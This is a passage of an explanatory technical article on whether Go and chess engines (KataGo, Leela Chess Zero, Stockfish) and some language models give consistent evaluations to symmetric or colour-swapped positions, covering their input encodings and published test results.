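KataGo has changed considerably since these tests. KaTrain, a program for practising Go, included KataGo 1.18.1 by August 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that KataGo has released networks based on transformers, the design behind large language models. AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, found that the strongest one gives significantly better analysis with the same number of simulations and misreads fewer complicated fights.

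If Wu's rule of thumb holds, a stronger network's evaluations should vary less with orientation, particularly in fights like xela's. The new design could also increase or reduce the differences. Earlier KataGo networks apply the same small filters across the board, but a filter can respond to a shape and not to its mirror image. A transformer relates distant points to each other directly and needs information about where each point is. It can learn to use that information differently in different corners. Gains in playing strength do not show which effect is larger.

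KataGo's opening books, which store its analysis for boards up to 9×9, treat symmetric versions of a position as the same position, so the versions cannot receive different evaluations. The shared evaluation can still be wrong, and the February 2026 update fixed various blind spots in the 9×9 books.

The observations from KataGo's logs and the Leela Zero forum do not establish a violation rate for Go. Measuring one would require evaluating a large sample of positions from real games in all eight orientations, first with the network alone and then after a fixed amount of search. Quiet positions and fights would need separate results, since xela's position suggests that an average over all positions could hide large differences in a few.

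## Which symmetries do Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish build into their inputs?

All eight orientations of a Go board are always equivalent, so a Go program can pick one at random before each network run. In chess, only the colour swap is always valid. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) and Stockfish both build it into their inputs by describing the board from the players' points of view rather than by White and Black. A position and its colour-swapped version therefore produce the same input, or almost the same, depending on small details of the encoding.

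### Leela's 112 planes

Leela's network receives 112 grids of 8×8 numbers, called planes. A plane for knights, for example, holds a 1 on each square with a knight and a 0 everywhere else. lczerolens, a Python library that re-implements Leela's classical input format, numbers the planes from 0 and fills them as follows.

| Planes | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| 0–5 | Pieces of the player to move, one plane per piece type |
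| 6–11 | The opponent's pieces |
| 12 | All ones if the position has occurred before |
| 13–103 | The same 13 planes for each of the seven previous positions |
| 104–105 | Whether the player to move may still castle queenside, kingside |
| 106–107 | The same for the opponent |
| 108 | All ones if Black is to move |
| 109 | Number of turns since the last capture or pawn move |
| 110 | All zeros |
| 111 | All ones |

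When White is to move, the boards keep their usual orientation. When Black is to move, the code puts Black's pieces in the planes for the player to move and flips every board top to bottom, including the earlier boards on which it was White's turn, so all eight boards face the same way. The flip takes little computation because Leela's program already stores positions in this form. The Chessprogramming wiki describes Leela's internal board as "own" and "opponent" pieces, plus a flag that records whether the colours are swapped.

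The network outputs its policy in the same flipped coordinates, so the program has to flip it back (reply in Balaz's *Input planes for neural network*, 2020). Black's move from e7 to e5 therefore uses the same policy entry as White's move from e2 to e4.

### The plane that marks Black's turn

Suppose White is to move, has a pawn on e4 and may still castle kingside. In the colour-swapped position, Black is to move, has a pawn on e5 and may still castle kingside. The flip moves the pawn from e5 to e4, and the castling right fills plane 105 in both cases. The two inputs differ only in plane 108, which holds zeros when White is to move and ones when Black is. That difference, in 64 of 7,168 numbers, is enough to break exact invariance.

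A convolutional network, the type Leela used first, starts by multiplying the numbers around each square by learned weights and adding them up. For each of its filters, the result at a square away from the edge is

h = b + (contribution of the other 111 planes) + k · w,

where b is a learned constant, w is the sum of the filter's weights for plane 108, and k is 1 if Black is to move and 0 otherwise. The plane therefore changes the constant from b to b + w whenever Black is to move. If training set all these weights to zero, colour-swapped positions would get identical outputs, but nothing forces it to. The network may even benefit from using the plane. White moves first and wins more often, so the fact that Black is to move says a little about who is likely to win. A perfect judge of the position wouldn't need this hint, but an imperfect network might use it.

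The history planes preserve the invariance as long as the colours are swapped in all eight boards. If earlier positions are missing, lczerolens can leave their planes empty or fill them with copies, treating both colours alike. White always starts, so in the first few moves of a game, a matching history for the swapped position has to begin from the starting position with Black to move.

History does affect the network's output, though, even when the position is the same. Cooke's *How Leela uses history planes* (2018) gives an example from an opening called the Jerome gambit. With the history planes filled, Leela castled. Without them, after a search of 2,000 positions, it pushed a pawn and allowed a bishop to pin and win its queen. A symmetry test that supplies the history for one position but not for its colour-swapped version would therefore mix the effect of the missing history with the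 effect of swapping colours.

### The same flag in the newer transformers

Leela's newer networks are transformers, which process the board as 64 squares instead of as a stack of grids. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 191 million parameters, Leela-CF, whose design has helped Leela beat Stockfish in several tournaments. For each square the network receives 112 numbers: 96 for the pieces on the eight boards, 8 for repetitions, 4 for castling rights, 1 for Black to move, 1 for the move counter, and a constant 0 and 1. The constants are left over from convolutional networks, where they were meant to help detect the edge of the board.

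The contents therefore match the classical planes, including the flag for Black to move. Monroe and colleagues kept the non-piece inputs for compatibility with Leela's software, and their initial experiments did not show that these inputs changed performance. This suggests that the network makes little use of the flag, but the values of individual colour-swapped pairs can differ even when average performance stays the same.

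The same paper also describes Maia-3, a family of networks that are exactly invariant under the colour swap. Maia-3 predicts the moves of human players. For each square, it receives the 96 piece numbers and 256 numbers that encode the two players' ratings. None of these numbers encodes colour, so if the ratings and the history are swapped along with the pieces, the input and output stay the same. Maia-3 also doesn't receive castling rights. If a king moved and returned to its square more than eight positions ago, the input is the same as if it had never moved, although the player can no longer castle.

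### Turning equivalent positions to one orientation

In spring 2020, Leela's developers added an input format that also uses the other symmetries of chess. The release notes quoted in *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?* list three formats for version 0.25: the existing one and two that extend it. The second can also encode castling in Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The third builds on the second and is meant to make the training data canonical, so that trivially equivalent positions have the same input. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) lists the third format as input format type 3, which allows "board flips and rotations".

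Such a format has to leave the board as it is while either player still has castling rights. Once neither does, it can use the left-right reflection, and once the pawns are gone too, it can use all eight orientations. Neither castling rights nor pawns return once lost, so the set of permitted orientations never shrinks during a game.

The format also needs a rule for choosing one version, and a simple one starts with the king of the player to move. Suppose there are no pawns or castling rights and this king stands on b6. A left-right reflection moves it to g6, in the right half of the board. A top-bottom reflection then moves it to g3, in the lower right quarter. Finally, a reflection in the diagonal from a8 to h1 moves it to f2, on or below that diagonal. The other pieces go through the same three reflections. Under this rule, the king of the player to move always ends up on one of ten squares,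 the same reduction that endgame tablebases use. If it lands on the diagonal, the positions of the other pieces determine whether to make the last reflection. After the network has run, the program reverses the three reflections, last one first, to return the policy to the original board.

To meet its stated aim, the format must do more than turn the board. It must also drop the plane that marks Black's turn, because that plane would give every colour-swapped pair different inputs. The earlier boards also cause problems. If the last move captured the last pawn, the current position allows a quarter turn, but the same turn applied to the previous board would show a pawn facing sideways. Two equivalent positions can also have different histories, so the network may still give them different values.

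The release notes for the first test build of Leela 0.26, from late June 2020, list further variants. The name of one, canonical_hectoplies, suggests that it counts turns without a capture or pawn move in units of 100.

### Which format Leela's networks use

According to Leela Chess Zero's *C++ interface*, each network file specifies its own input format, which defines the contents of the 112 planes. The same version of the program can therefore run both classical and canonical networks.

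Leela's main networks since 2022 appear to have kept the classical input format. The clearest evidence is that Chessformer's input, which follows Leela's scheme as closely as possible, includes a flag for Black to move. The canonical format is meant to give equivalent positions the same input, but this flag would give a position and its color-swapped equivalent different inputs.

Fluri and colleagues tested the Leela network T807785 in 2023. Its number places it in the T80 training run, which Leela Chess Zero started on 3 April 2022 with a convolutional network of 15 blocks and 512 filters. Mathiot, Goudet and Cazenave trained their own networks on T80 games, and their paper, *Optimized Kernels in MobileNet Architectures for Computer Chess*, describes the input as Leela's classic encoding, with 13 planes for each of eight positions and eight auxiliary planes. T807785 therefore probably used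 the classical format too. If it did, and the test supplied matching histories, only plane 108 could make its raw outputs differ between colour-swapped positions, apart from rounding.

The T80 games were also used to train later transformers. *Networks and Runs* lists BT4-it332 as the network that Leela's developers send to engine competitions, and gives a related network, BT4-spsa-1740, as an example of one trained on T80 data. This also suggests the classical format, but it is weaker evidence because developers can convert old games to a new format before training.

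As for the canonical format, the forum thread on Chess960 names one network from the same period, 712574, which the developers trained to test Chess960 support. That network therefore used the new castling encoding, but it may not have used the turned boards.

### How Stockfish describes a position

The alpha-beta search in Stockfish evaluates far more positions than Leela's search, so Stockfish's network has to be fast. It is an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), a design first used in shogi. Developers added it to the engine's code on 6 August 2020, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, followed on 2 September, according to *Stockfish NNUE*.

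The network's input is a long list of yes-or-no features. In the first version, called HalfKP, each feature combines the square of a king with the type and square of one other piece, such as "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". With 64 king squares, 64 piece squares and 10 types of piece (five for each side), there are 40,960 features. At most 30 are true at once, because a chess game has only 30 pieces besides the kings.

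The first layer adds up the weights of the features that are true. A typical move changes only a few features, so Stockfish subtracts the weights of the old ones and adds those of the new ones instead of recomputing the whole sum. A king move takes more computation because it changes every feature that involves that king.

Stockfish makes this list twice, once from each player's side with that player's own king. The network applies the same weights to both lists, so it needs a rule for translating Black's squares into White's. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) compares the rule to two players sitting on opposite sides of a board, each numbering the squares from their own top left corner. The square that one player calls n is 63 − n for the other, which amounts to rotating the board by 180 degrees.

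### From rotation to mirroring

Rotating the board is the wrong way to translate between White's and Black's views in chess, because it sends White's king from e1 to d8, while Black's king starts on e8. The Chessprogramming wiki traces the rule to shogi, which has no castling. A half turn there puts one player's king exactly where the other's starts, because the board has nine files and the king starts on the middle one. Someone opened an issue about the rotation in Stockfish's code on 17 August 2020, eleven days after the network arrived.

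The next table shows how three feature sets encode a king and a knight. The first two columns are a colour-swapped pair, and the third is the left-right mirror image of the first.

| Feature set | White: king g1, knight f3 | Black: king g8, knight f6 | White: king b1, knight c3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfKP (2020) | g1, f3 | b1, c3 | b1, c3 |
| HalfKAv2 (Stockfish 14) | g1, f3 | g1, f3 | b1, c3 |
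| HalfKAv2_hm | g1, f3 | g1, f3 | g1, f3 |

HalfKP encodes the colour-swapped position as the mirror image of the original, so the network gives both the same value only if it has learned that mirror images are worth the same. HalfKP does guarantee that a position and its colour-swapped mirror image (the second and third columns) get the same value.

A network that uses the same weights for Black's kingside and White's queenside in effect assumes that chess is symmetric from left to right. In October 2020, Ronald de Man, posting as syzygy (2020) in *NNUE Question*, argued that the program could therefore always reflect the king onto files a to d and keep only half the weights. The Chessprogramming wiki puts the full number of weights for the HalfKP inputs at about 10.5 million.

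Stockfish first corrected the rotation in its later HalfKA feature sets, which count the kings among the pieces. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, these sets flip the board top to bottom for Black, which makes the colour swap exact. Stockfish 14 used HalfKAv2, which has 11 × 64 × 64 = 45,056 features per side. It has 11 piece types instead of 12 because the two kings share one. Each feature already contains the square of the player's own king, so a separate type for that king would be redundant.

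HalfKAv2_hm then added the reflection that de Man had suggested, but onto the other half of the board. Stockfish mirrors the position so that the king is always on files e to h, according to a comment in its source code. That leaves 32 king squares and 22,528 features per side. Stockfish mirrors each player's list of features separately, based on that player's own king, so if White has castled kingside and Black queenside, it mirrors Black's list but not White's.

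Later versions kept this feature set as the network grew. For example, Stockfish's code uses it for a network with a first layer of 3,072 numbers. In 2026, Stockfish 18 added features that describe threats, and Stockfish 19 removed the redundant threat features and added features for pairs of pawns. Both symmetries remain exact only if the program flips and mirrors these new features with the pieces.

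The fixed orientation also affects what the network learns. Stockfish 19's developers rescored hundreds of billions of training positions with a strong Leela network. If Leela gives two mirror-image positions 0.3 and 0.5, Stockfish's network receives the same piece features with two different targets, and its best output for both is about 0.4.

### What mirroring ignores

HalfKAv2_hm mirrors the board even when a player can still castle. Suppose White can still castle with a king on e1 and a rook on h1. In the mirror image, the king is on d1, the rook is on a1 and castling is impossible. The two positions have identical piece features, so a network that uses only these features gives them the same value, even if White can save the king only by castling.

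Mirroring is only part of the cause, because Stockfish's features also leave out castling rights. Its network therefore can't distinguish two boards with the same pieces when White may castle on one but not on the other. Leela's input includes four planes for castling rights, which make the two boards distinguishable.

Search can correct some of this error. Stockfish generates moves from the actual position, so it considers castling when it is legal and compares the positions that follow. The error remains wherever the search stops with castling still available. It probably matters little in ordinary games, because they hardly ever reach a position with the king on d1 and the other pieces on their mirrored starting squares.

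The last table shows how each network treats the symmetries of chess before any search. "Learned" means that equivalent positions have different inputs, but both kinds are common in games, so training can, but may not, teach the network to treat them alike. "Neither" marks turns of the board that are valid only without pawns. Positions without pawns are probably too rare in games for training to teach these symmetries well. The canonical column assumes that the format achieves its stated aim and that the positions' histories match. The last column covers only the piece features.

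| Symmetry | Leela, classical | Leela, canonical | Stockfish, HalfKP | Stockfish, HalfKAv2_hm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour swap | Learned (one plane differs) | Exact by construction | Learned | Exact by construction |
| Left-right reflection, no castling rights | Learned | Exact by construction | Learned | Exact by construction |
| Both together, no castling rights | Learned | Exact by construction | Exact by construction | Exact by construction |
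| Quarter turns and top-bottom reflection, no pawns or castling rights | Neither | Exact by construction | Neither | Neither |

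## How often do chess engines disagree with themselves on equivalent positions?

The observations of Go networks cover only a handful of positions, but Fluri and colleagues evaluated hundreds of thousands of chess positions with Leela and Stockfish and counted how often equivalent positions received different evaluations. Other researchers have since run similar tests on Stockfish and traced many of the differences to its search.

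### The test of Leela Chess Zero

Leela searched each position with 400 nodes, building a search tree of about 400 positions. Fluri and colleagues chose this number to balance speed and strength, and they considered Leela superhuman at that setting. The search is still short, a quarter of the length AlphaGo Zero used in its training games. Leela ran on one processor thread and sent positions to the network one at a time, so that repeating a search would give the same result apart from negligible rounding differences.

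The number they compared was q, the average result that the search found for its best move, on the scale from −1 to 1. They applied four checks:

- Colour swap: the two positions should have the same q.
- Orientation: a position without pawns or castling rights should keep its q when the board turns.
- Forced move: if a player has only one legal move, q should be the same before and after it, with the sign reversed because the other player is now to move.
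- Recommended move: q should also stay about the same, with the sign reversed, after the move that Leela considers best.

Every check except orientation used 400,000 middlegame positions from Caissabase, a database of master games. Each position came after move 15 and had at least ten pieces on the board, including more than five that were not kings or pawns.

Positions without pawns are rare in master games, so for the orientation check a program generated 200,000 of them. It placed eight pieces at random, the same four for each side, which is one piece too many for a seven-piece tablebase to give the exact results. The program applied seven random symmetries to each board and recorded the largest difference in q.

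| Check | Above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orientation | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Colour swap | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Evaluations of equivalent positions differed by more than 0.05 for one pawnless position in five, but most of these differences were small. They differed by more than 0.5 for about 180 of the 200,000 positions, so at least one evaluation in each of those cases was wrong by more than 0.25. Swapping the colours produced a difference above 0.05 in about 1,600 of 400,000 positions, and one above 0.5 in fewer than 40.

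In the worst examples Fluri and colleagues show, turning the board or swapping the colours changed a player's estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. They calculated that chance as ½(q + 1 − d), where q is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing and d is the chance of a draw, both as estimated by Leela. With q = 0.2 and d = 0.6, for example, the player has a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing.

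### What the two move checks measure

The forced-move and recommended-move checks show how much Leela's evaluation changes when nothing important about the game has changed, though they do not involve symmetry. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, a new search put Black's chance at 0%, because White could now force checkmate. The error led Leela to recommend a losing move, whereas a violation of colour symmetry may have no effect on the game.

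Some of the smaller differences in these two checks probably come from how Leela calculates q. Suppose a player has one legal move, and after it the opponent has one good reply and several bad ones. In the search, 90% of visits go to the good reply, worth 0.30 to the opponent, and 10% go to the bad ones, worth −0.30 on average. Before the forced move, q is the average over all these visits, which is 0.24 from the opponent's side. After the forced move, q is the value of the best reply alone, which is 0.30. This difference of 0.06 would count among the 6.3%, even if the network and the search behaved identically both times.

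Fluri and colleagues also mention that an engine's evaluations become slightly more certain as the game approaches its end, so some change after each move is normal. Neither effect applies to colour swaps or changes of orientation, where the two searches start from positions with the same options and calculate q in the same way.

### Why orientation and colour swap gave such different rates

Differences above 0.05 were 50 times as common in the orientation check as in the colour-swap check. Fluri and colleagues did not test why, but their methods and Leela's design suggest three causes.

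Leela's input format probably matters most. The tested network probably used the classical format, in which swapping the colours changes only the plane that marks Black's turn. The search also starts with its moves in the same order, because Leela stores the board from the point of view of the player to move. By contrast, rotating the board a quarter turn moves nearly every piece to a different square of the input.

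The positions were also less familiar to Leela, which learns from games that rarely reach a position with no pawns and four pieces on each side. Pawns never return, so every later position in the search tree was unfamiliar too. Because the program placed the pieces at random, many probably stood where the opponent could capture them at once. The right evaluation then depends on finding a particular capture or check, and a small difference in the policy can determine whether a 400-node search finds it.

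Finally, the orientation check recorded the largest of several differences, while the colour-swap check recorded only one. If the orientation check compared each of the seven turned boards with the original, the average rate for a single comparison must be at least 20.2% / 7, or 2.9%, which is still seven times the colour-swap rate. If it compared all eight boards with each other, the average rate across the 28 pairs could be as low as 0.7%. The paper's description fits both readings, so taking the largest difference could explain a modest part of the gap between the two checks' rates or most of it.

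Running the colour swap on the synthetic positions would show how much their unfamiliarity contributes. Reflecting the middlegames without castling rights left to right would show how orientation affects evaluations of familiar positions. The paper reports neither test for Leela.

### More search reduces the differences slowly

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with between 1 and 3,200 nodes to measure the effect of search. They reported results for the orientation check only at 400 and 1,600 nodes.

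| Nodes | Recommended move, above 0.05 | Recommended move, above 0.25 | Orientation, above 0.05 | Orientation, above 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | – | – |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | – | – |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 20.2% | 0.6% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 0.06% | 15.0% | 0.4% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | – | – |

The first 100 nodes removed most of the large differences. After that, the number of violations fell more slowly, roughly following a power law in which each doubling of the search removed a similar fraction of them. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, reduced violations by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on the threshold. At that rate, reducing the share of differences above 0.05 from 6.5% to 1% would take about 110,000 nodes, although nobody has checked that the trend continues that far.

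Quadrupling the number of nodes reduced orientation violations less than recommended-move violations. The share with differences above 0.05 fell by 26% for orientations and 46% for recommended moves, while the share above 0.25 fell by 33% and 70%, respectively. The orientation run at 1,600 nodes used 50,000 positions instead of 200,000, so the rarest violations are hard to compare. The shares for more common violations should be reliable if both runs compared the same set of orientations.

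Leela's search method may explain the slower improvement. Like AlphaZero, Leela doesn't turn the board at random before each evaluation, so averaging over related positions may not remove an error that depends on the board's orientation. This is an inference from the design, because the experiment did not separate the network's outputs from the effects of the search.

### Searching for the worst positions

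Random sampling is an inefficient way to find large violations, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random pawnless boards and scored each by how much Leela's evaluation changed when the board was rotated 180 degrees. To create the next generation, it exchanged pieces between pairs of the boards with the largest differences, then made a random change, such as moving a piece, rotating the board or replacing one type of piece with another for both sides. It restarted with new boards after at most 20 generations and stopped once it had analysed 50,000 positions.

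They ran the algorithm three times, with Leela searching 1,600 nodes per position.

| Method | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random positions | 15.0% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Genetic algorithm, run 1 | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| Genetic algorithm, run 2 | 8.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Genetic algorithm, run 3 | 8.5% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

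Fluri and colleagues report up to nine times as many failures as random search, which matches the rates of 0.09% and 0.01% for differences above 0.75. This ratio is rough, because 0.01% of 50,000 positions is only about five. The second run did even better and found a difference above 1, which random search at 1,600 nodes never did.

The genetic algorithm found fewer small differences than random search, possibly because the algorithm looked only at the 180-degree rotation, while random search may have taken the largest difference over several orientations, as in the main test. If so, the table understates how much the algorithm helped.

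The algorithm's percentages do not estimate how often violations occur in chess, because it searches for positions with large violations and derives later boards from earlier ones. However, small changes to these positions would not lead to larger violations unless large violations were clustered among similar positions. The violations are therefore unlikely to be random noise in the network's output, and an opponent or tester who finds one may be able to find more in similar positions.

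### Stockfish's rates

Fluri and colleagues repeated the four checks with two versions of Stockfish 15.1. One used the engine's neural network, and the other used its older handcrafted evaluation, a set of formulas that human experts developed. Stockfish's developers have since removed the handcrafted evaluation.

To make the engines equally strong, the researchers adjusted Stockfish's node count until it scored about half the points in at least 1,000 games against Leela at 400 nodes. The network version needed about 81,000 nodes and the handcrafted version about 4.1 million, although the paper gives 1.4 million elsewhere. They also tested the handcrafted version at 81,000 nodes to separate the effect of evaluation from that of search. The table gives the share of differences above 0.05, with the share above 0.5 in brackets.

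| Check | Network, 81,000 nodes | Handcrafted, 4.1 million nodes | Handcrafted, 81,000 nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour swap | 25.0% (0.9%) | 16.4% (0.2%) | 25.8% (1.0%) |
| Orientation | 7.5% (1.8%) | 3.7% (0.4%) | 25.9% (6.9%) |
| Forced move | 11.1% (0.8%) | 15.6% (0.4%) | 25.0% (1.9%) |
| Recommended move | 25.6% (1.1%) | 17.0% (0.2%) | 23.2% (1.2%) |

Stockfish's 25.0% for the colour swap can't be compared directly with Leela's 0.4%, because the two numbers are on different scales. Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Differences in centipawns measure disagreement poorly, because a change from −200 to 200 turns a likely loss into a likely win, while an equally large change from 200 to 600 only makes a likely win more likely. Fluri and colleagues therefore used Stockfish's formula to convert centipawns into probabilities of a win, draw and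 loss, and calculated q from those.

Stockfish's converted scale still differs from Leela's. Leela's score reaches −1 or 1 only when it has found a forced checkmate, while Stockfish's converted score does so whenever the advantage is large enough. A pair of positions that Leela would score 0.5 and 0.8 might get 0.6 and 1 from Stockfish, so the same disagreement would look larger. According to Fluri and colleagues, this inflates Stockfish's differences by an unknown amount.

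Comparing the checks within each engine avoids much of this problem. For Leela, differences above 0.05 were 50 times as common for orientation as for the colour swap. For Stockfish's network version, they were less than a third as common on the same positions. Unfamiliar positions and taking a maximum can't explain Leela's pattern on their own, since both also applied to Stockfish. Part of the reversal may come from Stockfish's scale, because many random positions without pawns are probably clearly won, and Stockfish then reports 1 for every orientation. When Stockfish did violate orientation symmetry, the difference was often large. About a quarter of these violations exceeded 0.5, compared with one in 28 of its colour-swap violations.

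The high colour-swap rate is still surprising, because Stockfish 15.1's network should give a colour-swapped pair the same value. The runs at 81,000 nodes suggest that the search is the cause. The network and the handcrafted formulas evaluate positions very differently, yet their colour-swap rates were almost identical at every threshold up to 0.75. This would be expected if both evaluations treat the colours alike and the same search creates the differences. With about 50 times as many nodes, the handcrafted version's rate fell from 25.8% to 16.4%.

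Fluri and colleagues treat this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than a well-trained evaluation does. The colour-swap results fit that conclusion, but the orientation results fit it less well. At equal node counts, the handcrafted version had more than three times as many orientation violations as the network version. The quality of an evaluation function seems to matter a great deal for symmetries that the function does not guarantee.

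### How search creates a disagreement

Even if an evaluation function gives equivalent positions the same value, an engine can evaluate them differently after a search, because it has to examine the moves in some order.

Textbook alpha-beta search doesn't have this problem, because a search to a fixed depth returns the same value whatever order it tries the moves in, though some orders take longer. Stockfish, however, adds shortcuts that can make the result depend on that order. For example, it usually searches moves near the end of its list less deeply, on the assumption that the best moves come first.

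Suppose two moves, A and B, look equally good at first. On the original board, A is listed first, and Stockfish searches it to ten plies (a ply is one move by one player) but B to only eight. On the transformed board, B is listed first and is searched to ten. If B wins a queen on the ninth ply, only the second search will reach it. The network gave the same value to both positions in every corresponding pair, but the two searches covered different positions.

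Two studies have examined how often chess engines evaluate equivalent positions differently. *Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues, 2023) applied several checks to Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions. Metamorphic testing, a software engineering method for programs whose correct output is unknown, checks whether the outputs for related inputs have the right relation to each other. The checks included exchanging the colours and turning the board, reflecting the board, and replacing a piece with a better one, which should never make a player's position worse. Stockfish deviated noticeably from the expected result on all of them. The researchers suspected that the order of moves was the cause but did not test this.

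In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order in which Stockfish lists legal moves causes it to evaluate equivalent positions differently. They traced the search through the source code and found that transforming the board changes this order. They then built two modified versions of Stockfish. One sorted the moves in a fixed order, and the other used the matching order for the transformed board, so that if c3–c4 came first on one board, its mirror image f3–f4 came first on the other. Any difference caused by move order should disappear when each board is searched with its own version.

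The table shows their results for the colour exchange, on random positions and on positions from Lichess games. The differences appear to be measured in pawns.

| Positions | Depth in plies | Median difference | Mean difference | Differences that fell to exactly zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 10 | 0.10 | 3.23 | 95.4% |
| Random | 20 | 0 | 3.66 | 10.0% |
| Lichess | 10 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 64.5% |
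| Lichess | 20 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 4.9% |

At depth 10, move order clearly causes most of the violations. The evidence is much weaker at depth 20, where matching the move order completely removed only 5% to 10% of the differences. Martin and colleagues attribute about half of the differences to move order if a remaining difference below 0.4 counts as explained. This criterion is lenient, because half of the Lichess pairs differed by 0.06 or less before any change.

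Move order could still cause many of the other differences, though the experiment does not show how many. The modification controlled only the initial move list, and Stockfish reorders moves during the search based on what has worked so far. Over a long search, small differences elsewhere in the program have more chances to change which moves it examines.

The means in the table are much larger than the medians because of a few extreme cases. In more than 3% of the random positions and 0.4% of the Lichess positions, Stockfish found a forced checkmate in one version of the position but not the other.

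Reflecting the board left to right gave almost the same median differences as exchanging the colours, for both sets of positions and at both depths. Leela's rates for the two symmetries, by contrast, were far apart. The similarity here makes sense because the engine's network has both symmetries built in, so most of the disagreement has to come from the search.

Stockfish also deliberately adds a little randomness to its draw scores. In *Why does stockfish randomise draw evaluations?*, konsolas (2019) pointed out that the search randomly changed the score of a draw by plus or minus one unit when the remaining depth was more than 3. According to a comment in the code, this helped the engine avoid overlooking threefold repetitions. One unit is far too small to produce a difference of 0.05 directly, but it can decide which of two equally scored moves the search prefers, and the search may then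 continue differently on the two boards.

### Do the disagreements survive a deeper search?

Martin and colleagues also repeated the original tests, because they doubted that the results would apply to ordinary use. Méndez and colleagues had searched to a depth of only 10 plies, and their data included random positions and checkmate puzzles. Martin and colleagues interviewed four strong players, two of them grandmasters, who all said that a depth of 10 was not enough for any purpose. Those who analysed games on their own computers wanted a depth of about 30.

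Both studies used the same rule for deciding whether two evaluations x and y agree. After any necessary change of sign, the pair passes if

|x − y| ≤ ε or |x − y| / (|x| + |y|) ≤ δ.

The second condition allows a large difference when both evaluations show a large advantage, such as 1,000 and 1,100 centipawns. With strict limits of ε = 10 centipawns and δ = 0.05, 30.9% of the pairs in the colour-exchange test failed at a depth of 10. With loose limits of 100 centipawns and 0.5, 10.5% failed.

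Testing an engine at a single depth can mislead, as a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games shows. At depth 20, Stockfish 15 gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns. With the colours swapped, it gave Black, who now had White's old position, an advantage of 2.17 pawns. The absolute difference is 151 centipawns and the relative difference is 151/283, or 0.53, so the pair fails even the loose limits. Yet under the medium limits of 25 centipawns and 0.25, the same pair passed at every depth from 12 to 19, at 21, and at every depth from 25 to 30.

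On the original mixture of positions, the failure rate in the colour-exchange test was on average 6.9 percentage points higher at depths of 15 and 20 than at 10. Greater depth did help on positions from real games, where increasing it from 10 to 20 reduced the failure rate by an average of 7.7 points across all limits. Even at a depth of 10, only about 1% of these positions failed the loosest limits. On 21,000 Lichess positions, the left-right reflection test failed in 3.4% of cases on average at a depth of 20, and almost never when the limit allowed a difference of more than 30 centipawns. The interviewed players said that 30 centipawns can matter in a quiet opening, but much larger changes may be acceptable in a chaotic position.

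Martin and colleagues then let Stockfish analyse 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, with no depth limit. In every case the violations stopped at some depth and did not return. They conclude that the disagreements result from how modern engines explore moves and are not a bug. Making the order of moves symmetric would require more computation without making the engine stronger.

That is a reasonable conclusion for Stockfish's developers, who care about the move the engine finally plays, but individual evaluations can still be wrong. At a depth of 20, Stockfish was wrong about at least one version of Carlsen's position, and someone who stopped the analysis there would have received a misleading answer. The 25.0% disagreement rate that Fluri and colleagues measured comes from searches of 81,000 nodes, which take Stockfish only a fraction of a second on a modern computer. Given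 the results above, a long analysis should produce far fewer disagreements.

### Newer engines

Martin and colleagues also tested Stockfish 16, which gave similar results to Stockfish 15, with somewhat fewer violations. Stockfish and Leela have both changed a great deal since then. Stockfish has reached version 19, and Monroe and colleagues report that their transformer design added more than 100 Elo points to Leela's strength. No comparable symmetry test of the 2025 or 2026 engines appears to have been published, so the measured rates are for older versions. Stronger engines probably produce fewer large violations for the same amount of search.

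### Language models on transformed boards

Language models that judge positions without an engine can contradict themselves by several pawns. *Beyond Accuracy* (Song, Wang et al., 2025) asked six models for centipawn scores, using about 3,000 positions in total. GPT-5.1's scores changed by an average of 2,531 centipawns when the board was rotated, 217 after a colour swap and 181 after a left-right reflection. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the averages were 627, 199 and 196. Not all of these changes are real contradictions. The rotation test correctly used only positions without pawns, but the reflection test moved castling rights to the other side of the board instead of excluding positions that had them. The paper's description of the colour swap doesn't mention flipping the board. Without the flip, a white pawn one step from promotion becomes a black pawn six steps away, so the values need not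 match. The averages also depend heavily on a few extreme scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave one position +8,500 and its colour-swapped version −30,000, which adds as much to the total as 385 pairs that differ by a pawn. On the rotation test, which has the soundest design of the three, GPT-5.1 did worst of the six models, although its scores for untransformed positions were the second closest to Stockfish's.

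## Why does training on every orientation not make a network invariant?

AlphaGo's policy network was trained on all eight orientations of every position, yet averaging its outputs over the eight still changed its preferred move in some positions. Training on every orientation gives a network more examples but does not restrict what it can compute. Training never compares the outputs for two orientations, which become more alike only because both are moved towards the same target.

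### An invariant function has the lowest loss

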